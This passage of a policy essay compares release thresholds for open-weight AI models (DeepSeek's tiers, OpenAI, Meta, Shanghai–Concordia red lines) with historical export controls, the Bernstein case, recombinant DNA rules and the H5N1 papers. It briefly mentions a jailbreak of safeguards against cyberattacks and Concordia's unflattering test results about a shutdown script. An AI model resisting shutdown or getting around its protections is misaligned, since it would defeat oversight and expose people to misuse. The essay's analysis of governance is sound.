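Meta also relied on judgement. Researchers inside and outside the company contributed evidence, and senior managers made the decision. Meta's reason was that the science of evaluation could not yet produce definitive measures of risk. That was a fair description of the field, but relying on judgement left outsiders with no score against which to check a decision.

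In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, under updated rules called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The 2025 version is therefore useful mainly as an example of how a company that published weights tried to define which models it would not publish.

### Red lines and yellow lines

DeepSeek takes its red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. It is separate from the open-weight framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. The first version of the Frontier framework, from July 2025, sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk.

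Below the yellow line, a developer may release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should strengthen its protections and control who gets access. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The two institutions wanted developers to improve safety at the same pace as capability, and the yellow line gives developers time to do so before a model's risk becomes intolerable.

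Version 2.0, which DeepSeek uses, has five red lines across the four areas of risk, according to 观察者网. This version defines risk by the setting in which people use a model, who might cause harm with it and what it enables them to do. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. For example, a laboratory might safely give a model with strong hacking skills to 50 vetted defenders, but publishing the model would make it available to every criminal with enough hardware to run it.

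The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rule | Indicator | Threshold | Who decides | Response | Is the result published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek L2 | Ability in each area | Strongest downloadable model | Ethics committee | Red-line analysis and extra conditions | Summary in the model card |
| DeepSeek L3 | Ability in each area | Leading closed models | Ethics committee | Withhold the weights unless there is a documented margin | Summary, but no promise to publish the margin analysis |
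| OpenAI High, 2025 | For gpt-oss, ability after worst-case fine-tuning | In biology, meaningful help to novices beyond 2021 tools | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group | No release without sufficient safeguards | Scores and conclusion, but not the pass marks |
| Meta High, 2025 | Contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Significant help | Senior managers | Keep the model inside the company and reduce the risk | Summary in model cards |
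| Shanghai–Concordia yellow line | Risk in each area | Early-warning level | The developer using the framework | Stronger protections and controlled access | Depends on the developer |
| Shanghai–Concordia red line | Risk in each area | Intolerable level | The developer using the framework | Suspend development or deployment | Depends on the developer |

### A moving reference or a fixed line?

DeepSeek's tiers change whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. Suppose that six months after the worked example, a rival has published weights that score 75 in hacking, and the best closed model scores 85. DeepSeek's model is no less capable and still scores 72, but it has fallen from L3 to L1 in hacking, so DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis for that area.

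In AISI's tests, the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would now be L1 for cyberattacks, even though it might be about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered in April to be too dangerous for general access.

DeepSeek can reply that withholding such a model would achieve little, because attackers would use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. That is a good reason to publish the model, but not to skip the red-line analysis. If the strongest downloadable model is already over a red line, every new model just below it may be too, and governments and defenders need to know. Someone should therefore regularly check the strongest downloadable model against the red lines. One laboratory could do this for all developers.

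The closed models used as the reference point also change. If closed developers release stronger models quickly, a DeepSeek model with a given ability falls from L3 to L2 and becomes easier to publish. If they slow down, the L3 threshold stays where it is and DeepSeek's models reach it sooner. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic recently postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. A long pause of that kind by all the closed developers would make DeepSeek's rules stricter, even though DeepSeek would have no part in the decision.

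DeepSeek may also find the closed models hard to measure. It tests its own model without filters, but it can use a rival's model only through the rival's service, where filters may block questions about hacking or viruses. The closed model would then look weaker than it is, and DeepSeek's model would reach L3 too early. This error favors safety, but it could lead the company to withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

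Fixed lines avoid these problems but are harder to apply. A developer can assign relative tiers by running several models on the same test, whereas using a red line requires knowing what a score means for harm in the world. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its own framework to the leading models of the time and found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most were over the yellow line in biology and chemistry. If the laboratory cannot always place a model using its own framework, a small developer is unlikely to manage it.

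DeepSeek's combination is therefore sensible in principle. The company uses simple comparisons to identify models that might add risk and saves the difficult analysis for those. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the highest tier requires documented evidence of a sufficient margin. If DeepSeek cannot measure the risk well enough to show that margin, the weights should therefore stay private. The rule provides the default that NTIA's template lacked, at least for L3.

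### When a rival publishes first

Some developers also reserve the right to relax their rules because of what others do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements only if it:

- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
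- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The company reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. It adds the third condition to prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

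OpenAI's third condition considerably limits how the clause applies to open weights. If a rival publishes a dangerous model with no working safeguards, almost any hosted service is more protective, but a second set of published weights is more protective only if its safeguards survive modification. OpenAI could therefore use the clause to justify loosening ChatGPT's filters, but would struggle to justify publishing the weights of an equally dangerous model this way.

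DeepSeek's tiers have the same effect without a special clause. When a rival publishes a model, the reference changes and the conditions for DeepSeek's next release relax automatically, so the company has no rule change to announce. Meta's word "uniquely" could work in a similar way. If people could already download a model that made an attack possible, a new model would no longer do so uniquely, though Meta might still have rated it High.

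The justification for these provisions is that a developer that holds back alone may lose users without making anyone safer. But they also let one developer's mistake lower the standard for all the others. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of publishing a model that exceeds the danger threshold, through carelessness or honest error. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and the provisions could then allow the others to relax their rules.

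Developers could narrow such a clause to reduce its risk while keeping its benefit. A rival's release should count only in the area where testers have confirmed that the rival's model is at least as dangerous. It should not justify releasing a model that is cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the rival's, since that model could still enable new attackers. DeepSeek could also improve its policy by adopting OpenAI's requirement to announce the change. The model card could state that a model had been L3 and explain which release had moved it to L1.

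### Who judges the result?

All four sets of rules leave the decision to the developer. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, and may invite outside experts. Liu reports that its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. This should make it harder for a release team to influence a test, but some people who vote on the result still have commercial reasons to publish.

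The internal committee can meet quickly and can see unreleased models and confidential test results. It can also consider evidence that a numerical rule would miss, such as an unusual failure in one test. An outside body would need access, technical staff and a way to protect trade secrets. But Liu doubts that outsiders can count on a company to enforce promises it wrote itself when safety conflicts with revenue.

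Publication could partly make up for the lack of an outside judge. Once the weights are public, outsiders can check DeepSeek's L1 and L2 grades fairly easily by running the new model and its downloadable rivals on the same tests. Exposing an incorrect grade would embarrass the company, but too late to stop that release. Outsiders cannot check an L3 decision in the same way, because the company records the safety margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

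Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous. Chinese companies may have another motive. Experts told Digitimes that the authorities' concern about AI risks leads firms to keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. DeepSeek could still publish where the red line is, how large the margin is and the names of any outside reviewers.

Concordia AI already provides some outside review, having tested V4-Pro for DeepSeek and published the results, including the unflattering ones about the shutdown script. But it also helped write the red lines, so it is poorly placed to judge independently whether they are set correctly. For an L3 model, DeepSeek could ask a different organisation to review the margin, and decide how large it must be before the tests begin.

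## What do export controls show about numerical thresholds?

Export controls are legally binding, whereas a developer can change its own release rules at any time. US officials have tied export controls to numbers for decades, so there is a long record of how well such thresholds hold up over time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use products, which have both civilian and harmful or military uses.

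The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items. Each entry has a code, and many have a technical threshold, such as a minimum speed. An exporter checks whether its product meets the threshold, then whether the destination, the buyer and the intended use require a licence. If they do, and no exception applies, it must get the licence before the sale. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US also counts as an export.

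Open weights fit badly into export controls for two reasons. First, the rules generally exclude published technology and software, which keeps textbooks and scientific papers out of the licensing system but also means there is usually nothing left to license once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download. Second, licensing officers consider who will receive a product and what they will do with it, and a public download has no particular recipient. A licence to publish a model would in effect allow its export to everyone, including people under sanctions.

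The exclusion has exceptions. Since 2020, for example, BIS has controlled the online posting of files that are ready to use for 3D printing a gun. The government could try to write a similar exception for model weights, though it would face a free-speech challenge.

### Computers that outran the limit

In the 1990s, the US restricted exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. Officials rated a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure engineers calculated from its design. The limits varied by country. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

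| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. An exporter selling a 10,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese university needed a licence in 1998 but not at the end of 2000. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop launched in 1999, was fast enough to fall under the controls for some countries.

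Congress made the numbers harder to update. Under a 1997 law, the president had to wait 180 days after notifying Congress before raising the computer speed above which exporters had to report planned sales to these countries. At the average pace in the table, the right limit would have risen by about 30% during the wait.

Officials' measure of computer speed also became outdated. In December 2000, Congress's auditors called the system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful computer. BIS adopted a different measure in 2006. NTIA warned against relying on the size of AI models because a size limit has a similar weakness.

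Government studies in the 1990s used a useful method for choosing the export limit for computers. They estimated how powerful the machines were that anyone could already buy, and how powerful a computer had to be for important military work. A limit made sense only between these two levels. When foreign companies could build fast computers from widely sold chips, the lower level rose and the range shrank.

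For open weights, the lower level is the strongest model people can already download, and the upper level is the capability that would make a release too dangerous. Once the lower level passes the upper one, the limit no longer works, but that doesn't make the models below it harmless. A 10,000-MTOPS computer was just as useful to a weapons designer in 2000 as in 1998, but by 2000 officials could no longer keep weapons designers from getting one.

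### Encryption and the length of a key

The US also controlled exports of encryption based on the length of the key. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could export some mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review, but they usually needed a licence for anything stronger.

In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so searching them at the same rate would have taken about 26 years. Eighteen months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

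The government relaxed the limit slowly. From 1997, it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys, and it dropped that condition at the end of 1998. In January 2000, it allowed exports of products with keys of any length to most non-government customers after a single technical review.

A strong argument for this change was that foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US. Meanwhile, the controls were costing American companies sales.

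An outdated limit on encryption also did more damage than one on computers, because it exposed customers to thieves rather than just costing exporters sales. In 2015, long after the controls ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### Bernstein's code

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The US government told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

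In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not get adequate court review.

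The judges did not decide that all software is speech, and they left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form that computers run. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules, and from January 2000 people could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government of the web address. The case therefore left no binding appeals decision on source code or model weights.

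### A threshold for weights that never took effect

BIS issued its first general control on AI model weights in January 2025, in the Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but a new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for trusted companies from the US and close allies. Freely available weights were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

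As a result, a company might have needed a licence to store a model's weights in one secure foreign data centre, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world. BIS reasoned that the best open-weight models were then weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for the time being. That judgement was about conditions in 2025 and would have needed a review date.

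Open-weight models also affected the limit for closed ones, because a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. If officials compared models by training compute, publishing the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would exempt a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. This avoided restricting weights that were less powerful than those anyone could already download. Like DeepSeek's tiers, though, it allowed one developer's release to relax the rule for others without anyone showing that the others' models were safe.

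Even without the adjustment, the limit would soon have become outdated. If leading developers use four times as much compute each year, a model at the limit might use more compute than any other today, but in two years the leading model would use sixteen times as much. A regulator would then have to raise the limit repeatedly, as with computers, or license many ordinary models.

BIS gave companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before that period ended, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the threshold was never tested in practice.

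Some proposals would have extended export controls to open-weight models, including Senator Josh Hawley's proposed ban on trade in AI models with China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such controls would be easy to evade through intermediaries or theft, would do nothing about misuse inside the US, and would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity. It recommends assessing each model's risk under independent oversight and limiting the riskiest ones to vetted researchers. This is a good argument against controls based on the recipient's country, but a weaker one against a rule that keeps a dangerous model from everyone.

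### The directive of June 2026

According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the US government's first actual use of export controls on an AI model was the June 12, 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that BIS required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, and that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time.

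The legal theory was also new. Anthropic's customers never received the weights, but sent questions to its computers and got answers. The Commerce Department had for years generally treated this kind of access as a service, not as an export of the software.

Unlike the older controls, the directive also had no published threshold. The government cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' protections against helping with cyberattacks. But no public rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be, which test would show it or what Anthropic had to prove to get the models back. Another developer could not have tested its own model to find out whether it would face a similar directive. Anthropic made much the same complaint at the time.

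Officials can reasonably reply that a fixed list would have been too slow, because a newly discovered jailbreak may need a response within days and no one can write a parameter for every weakness in advance. This supports an emergency power, but it could still come with a deadline for officials to give their reasons and a test for lifting the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking capabilities could give a hostile user real advantages if its protections failed. They still oppose the directive because it showed foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised its borderless access. They say the timing was not a coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response to the directive, but Z.ai could not have built the model in a day, so the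 episode is better evidence about marketing than about the directive's effects.

They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of this growth came before June. This growth shows that customers had alternatives, which makes denying them one American model less effective.

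### China's proposal of October 2026

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list (商务部, 2026). According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the list covers prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which go through an official review.

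Widely shared posts reported limits of 2 trillion parameters or 10^26 operations. The main text of the announcement, No. 48 of 2026, contains neither figure, but both are in its annex. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
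- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the 2-trillion-parameter limit. The annex sets further conditions based on data, including a complete ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data".

A model can meet one of the first two limits without meeting the other, because one measures size and the other measures training compute. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their network for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it meets the size limit but uses only about an eighth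 of the compute limit. A model with 200 billion parameters, all active, that trains on 100 trillion tokens is a tenth of the size but needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which crosses the compute limit. Neither size nor training compute measures whether a model can help with an attack.

The ranking changes automatically, so officials would not have to amend the threshold as models improve. A model ranked ninth would be restricted, but if three better ones came out just before its export, it would rank twelfth and might need no licence. Rank is a reasonable measure of whether China would be giving away leading technology, but a poor measure of danger, because a model in twelfth place can be more dangerous than last year's leader.

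荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 says it is in the top ten. Even so, the proposal excludes technology already in the public domain, so it would not restrict DeepSeek V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exclusion would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

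New open-weight releases do not get the same exemption. 商务部 (2026) told reporters that they would qualify for automatic licences, and that exports could go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them. A company would therefore have to notify the government of a release that crosses the threshold, but the government would not normally stop it.

Some technologies are on the list because they could be misused. The ministry proposes to prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It is unclear how either entry would apply to a general model that can do these things. The developer would need to know before publishing the model, since the first entry could mean a ban and the second an automatic licence.

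The proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce and the June directive treat hosted models in opposite ways. The Chinese proposal would not control foreign use through an app, website or programming interface, even if the model is restricted, but it would control the transfer of the technology for others to run abroad.

| Control | Threshold | Foreign use of a hosted model | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
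| US Diffusion rule, withdrawn | 10^26 operations, adjusted for the strongest open-weight model | No licence | No licence |
| US directive, June 2026 | None published; two named models | Licence | Not covered |
| Chinese proposal | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or top-ten rank | No licence | Automatic licence for new releases |

The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because only a transfer of weights is irreversible. It also suits Chinese companies commercially, because they could keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October proposal is milder than what Chinese officials discussed in July. The same article reports that they had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

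One duty took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must now register before they sell or license listed technology abroad, and the duty also covers exports already under way. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered some of its models.

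Registration is not a licence, although *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes this as an approval. Registration shows that the companies had reported their exports, not that officials had tested the models and found them safe. Public comments on the proposal closed on November 15. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the list. If it acts quickly enough, this would avoid some of the trouble with computer speeds.

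### Can a government license publication?

An American version of China's system would have to deal with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The argument for treating weights as speech starts from *Bernstein*. Researchers publish weights to share results, and other researchers study and change them. Requiring a licence to publish them would let the government decide which scientific work people may see. The opposing argument is that programmers can read the ideas in source code, while weights are billions of numbers produced by an algorithm. Nobody reads weights as an explanation, and most people download them to run them, so they are more like object code.

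Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them because of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The judges treated the order as aimed at the program's function rather than its ideas. A government could similarly argue that it wants to stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks, whatever ideas its weights contain. It would still have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

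A safer licensing system would include protections that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove that the law allowed the ban, and the court had to rule promptly. Similarly, an agency might have 30 days to test a model before it must allow publication of the weights or ask a judge to block it.

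This would conflict with a trigger that withholds a model whenever evidence is missing, because the developer could publish if the agency ran out of time or could not measure the risk. A government that wanted a more cautious default would need to persuade the courts that weights deserve less protection than films, or make sure its testers could finish in time.

Numerical thresholds can help a licensing system in court because they limit officials' discretion, and too much discretion was one of the faults the *Bernstein* judges found. But the clearest numbers may still be hard to defend. A limit of 2 trillion parameters, for example, would be easy to apply but would cover many harmless models and miss smaller dangerous ones. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly but requires more judgement. Using size only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for training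 compute, would ease both problems.

These problems arise only when the government makes the decision. A company that keeps its weights private under its own threshold does not violate anyone's First Amendment rights.

### Where controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A good chokepoint is a place that a dangerous model or its user has to pass through and where a government can stop them.

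A government can control the weights themselves only while the developer holds every copy. Even a brief control at this point can be effective, but it applies only to developers that are in the government's jurisdiction or that it can pressure. The US could not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2 by refusing the company a licence.

Controls on computing apply earlier than controls on weights. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, and training a leading model takes many of them. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also included a warning to cloud companies about customers from certain countries who wanted help training a model covered by 4E091. A cloud company can see a large training run before any weights exist, but it can see only how much computing the run uses, not what the model will be able to do.

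The evidence on chip controls is mixed. AsiaOne reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Graylin and Rosenwasser respond that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening and that the controls may have pushed China to build cheaper, open models. Both can be true, since controls can slow a rival while giving it a reason to become self-sufficient. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without them.

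After a model's weights are published, a government can still control some of the other things a misuser needs, such as rented processors for running a very large model or expert help with adapting it. These controls would do little about a model that runs on a laptop. Controls on synthetic DNA and other materials may be more effective in that case.

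## How did regulators of other technologies decide under uncertainty?

Officials often raised the export limits on computers too late. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was also slow to revise its 1970s rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into another. Nobody knew whether the technique was dangerous. NIH therefore began with strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in, but the first major revision took two and a half years.

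### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by inserting a foreign gene into a small loop of bacterial DNA and putting the loop into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain would escape and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They set no measurable condition for ending the pause, but called for an international meeting early the next year to reconsider. Many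 scientists protested, yet all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They still had little evidence about the hazards of recombinant DNA. After four days of argument, they approved a provisional statement, with only four or five voting against it (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Two of those were James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the earlier letter asking for a pause in some of the experiments.

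The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended letting most experiments resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. The statement advised deferring a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

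NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary hospital laboratory practice (P1) to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakening the bacteria. The middle level required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and NIH had to see survival data before it approved a strain.

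That survival rate was a testable threshold, but matching experiments to levels was mostly guesswork. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, joked in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafting committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

Better evidence came in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Fredrickson admits that the drafters, who were molecular biologists, should have consulted specialists in infection, who might have told them much of this earlier. He also admits that the guidelines needed revision within six months. But NIH had not written a procedure for revising them. The new version had to go through public hearings, an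 environmental assessment and a departmental review before it came out in December 1978.

The revised guidelines lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted others. They also set a procedure for further changes. Anyone could now propose one, and NIH would publish it at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The committee voted, and an official then decided. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that NIH relaxed them further in 1980 and 1981 for the *E. coli* strain K-12, which researchers used in about 80% of studies.

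NIH also changed who judged the risks. Its committee began with 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and had the risks reviewed by a board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting Harvard and MIT proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Laypeople can evidently reach a sensible decision on a technical risk if they have enough time, but a developer about to publish a model may not want to wait that long.

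Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite this as a case where experts' fears proved unfounded, but supporters of restraint can answer that the full pause lasted only seven months and that scientists could not have known in 1974 whether the experiments were safe. Berg and Singer, who both helped organise Asilomar, think the strict start was worthwhile because it helped to avoid restrictive national laws.

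Model weights resemble altered bacteria more closely in testing than in release. Biologists could study the bacteria inside a sealed laboratory and sterilise the cultures if something went wrong, much as a developer can test a model on its own computers. Weakened bacteria also resemble models trained without dangerous knowledge, but people who download a model can retrain it to add that knowledge, whereas nobody was trying to make the bacteria strong again. NIH had power over most of the researchers because it funded them, but private companies could choose whether to follow its guidelines. Most AI developers today have no government grants that could be withheld.

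### The bird flu papers

Publishing a scientific paper is a closer comparison, because nobody can take back what readers have learned from it. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*.

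The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended cutting important details from both papers and giving the full versions only to selected scientists (National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*). The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses (CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012)).

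Three months later, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, NSABB (2012) changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further changes. According to NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012), the board's reasons were that the information was directly useful for flu surveillance and did not appear to enable misuse that would endanger the public. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had been able to explain how few mutations the viruses already in circulation would need. This made the work more useful for detecting a pandemic strain, though it might also have interested someone trying to make one.

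The board was right to reconsider when it got better information. But in December it had not said what would change its advice, so outsiders could not tell whether the revised papers had met its standard or its members had lowered it. Before reading the revisions, the board could have agreed to judge them on whether the methods would save a trained virologist more than, say, six months of work, and whether health agencies could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain. Members might still have split 12 to 6 on the answers, but everyone would have known what they disagreed about.

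The timing was also poor because the experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Over the following years, the US government moved its main controls on "gain-of-function" research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities) to the point when an agency decides whether to fund the work.

| Date | Action | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
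| March 2012 | Agencies must review research they fund for possible misuse | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins |
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals |
| December 2017 | Pause ends; the health department reviews projects before funding them | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
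| May 2024 | New combined policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025 | A wider range of agents, in two categories of risk |
| May 5, 2025 | Order to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to rewrite the 2024 policy | Work that makes an agent more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society |

The 2014 pause came after accidents with anthrax and flu viruses in federal laboratories and lasted more than three years. Under the rules that replaced it, reviewers had to ask whether the expected benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The weak point in these rules was the phrase "reasonably anticipated". In 2023, Congress's auditors found that the health department had given agencies no standard for interpreting it, so two agencies could disagree about whether the same proposal needed a review.

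The 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. On June 18, NIH told institutions to check all their projects by June 30 (Elliott, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argues that decades of earlier policy had lacked enforcement, transparency and central oversight. Even if that is right, stopping the work before writing the replacement rules left laboratories 12 days to apply a broad definition to everything they were doing.

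The two papers are the best of these comparisons for model weights, but they differ in three important ways. Someone who reads a virology paper still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, while a model may supply some of the skill. The board could read both papers in full before it voted, but nobody can list everything a model can do by reading its weights. Developers also cannot yet promise to remove dangerous knowledge from a model as completely as an editor can delete a paragraph of methods.

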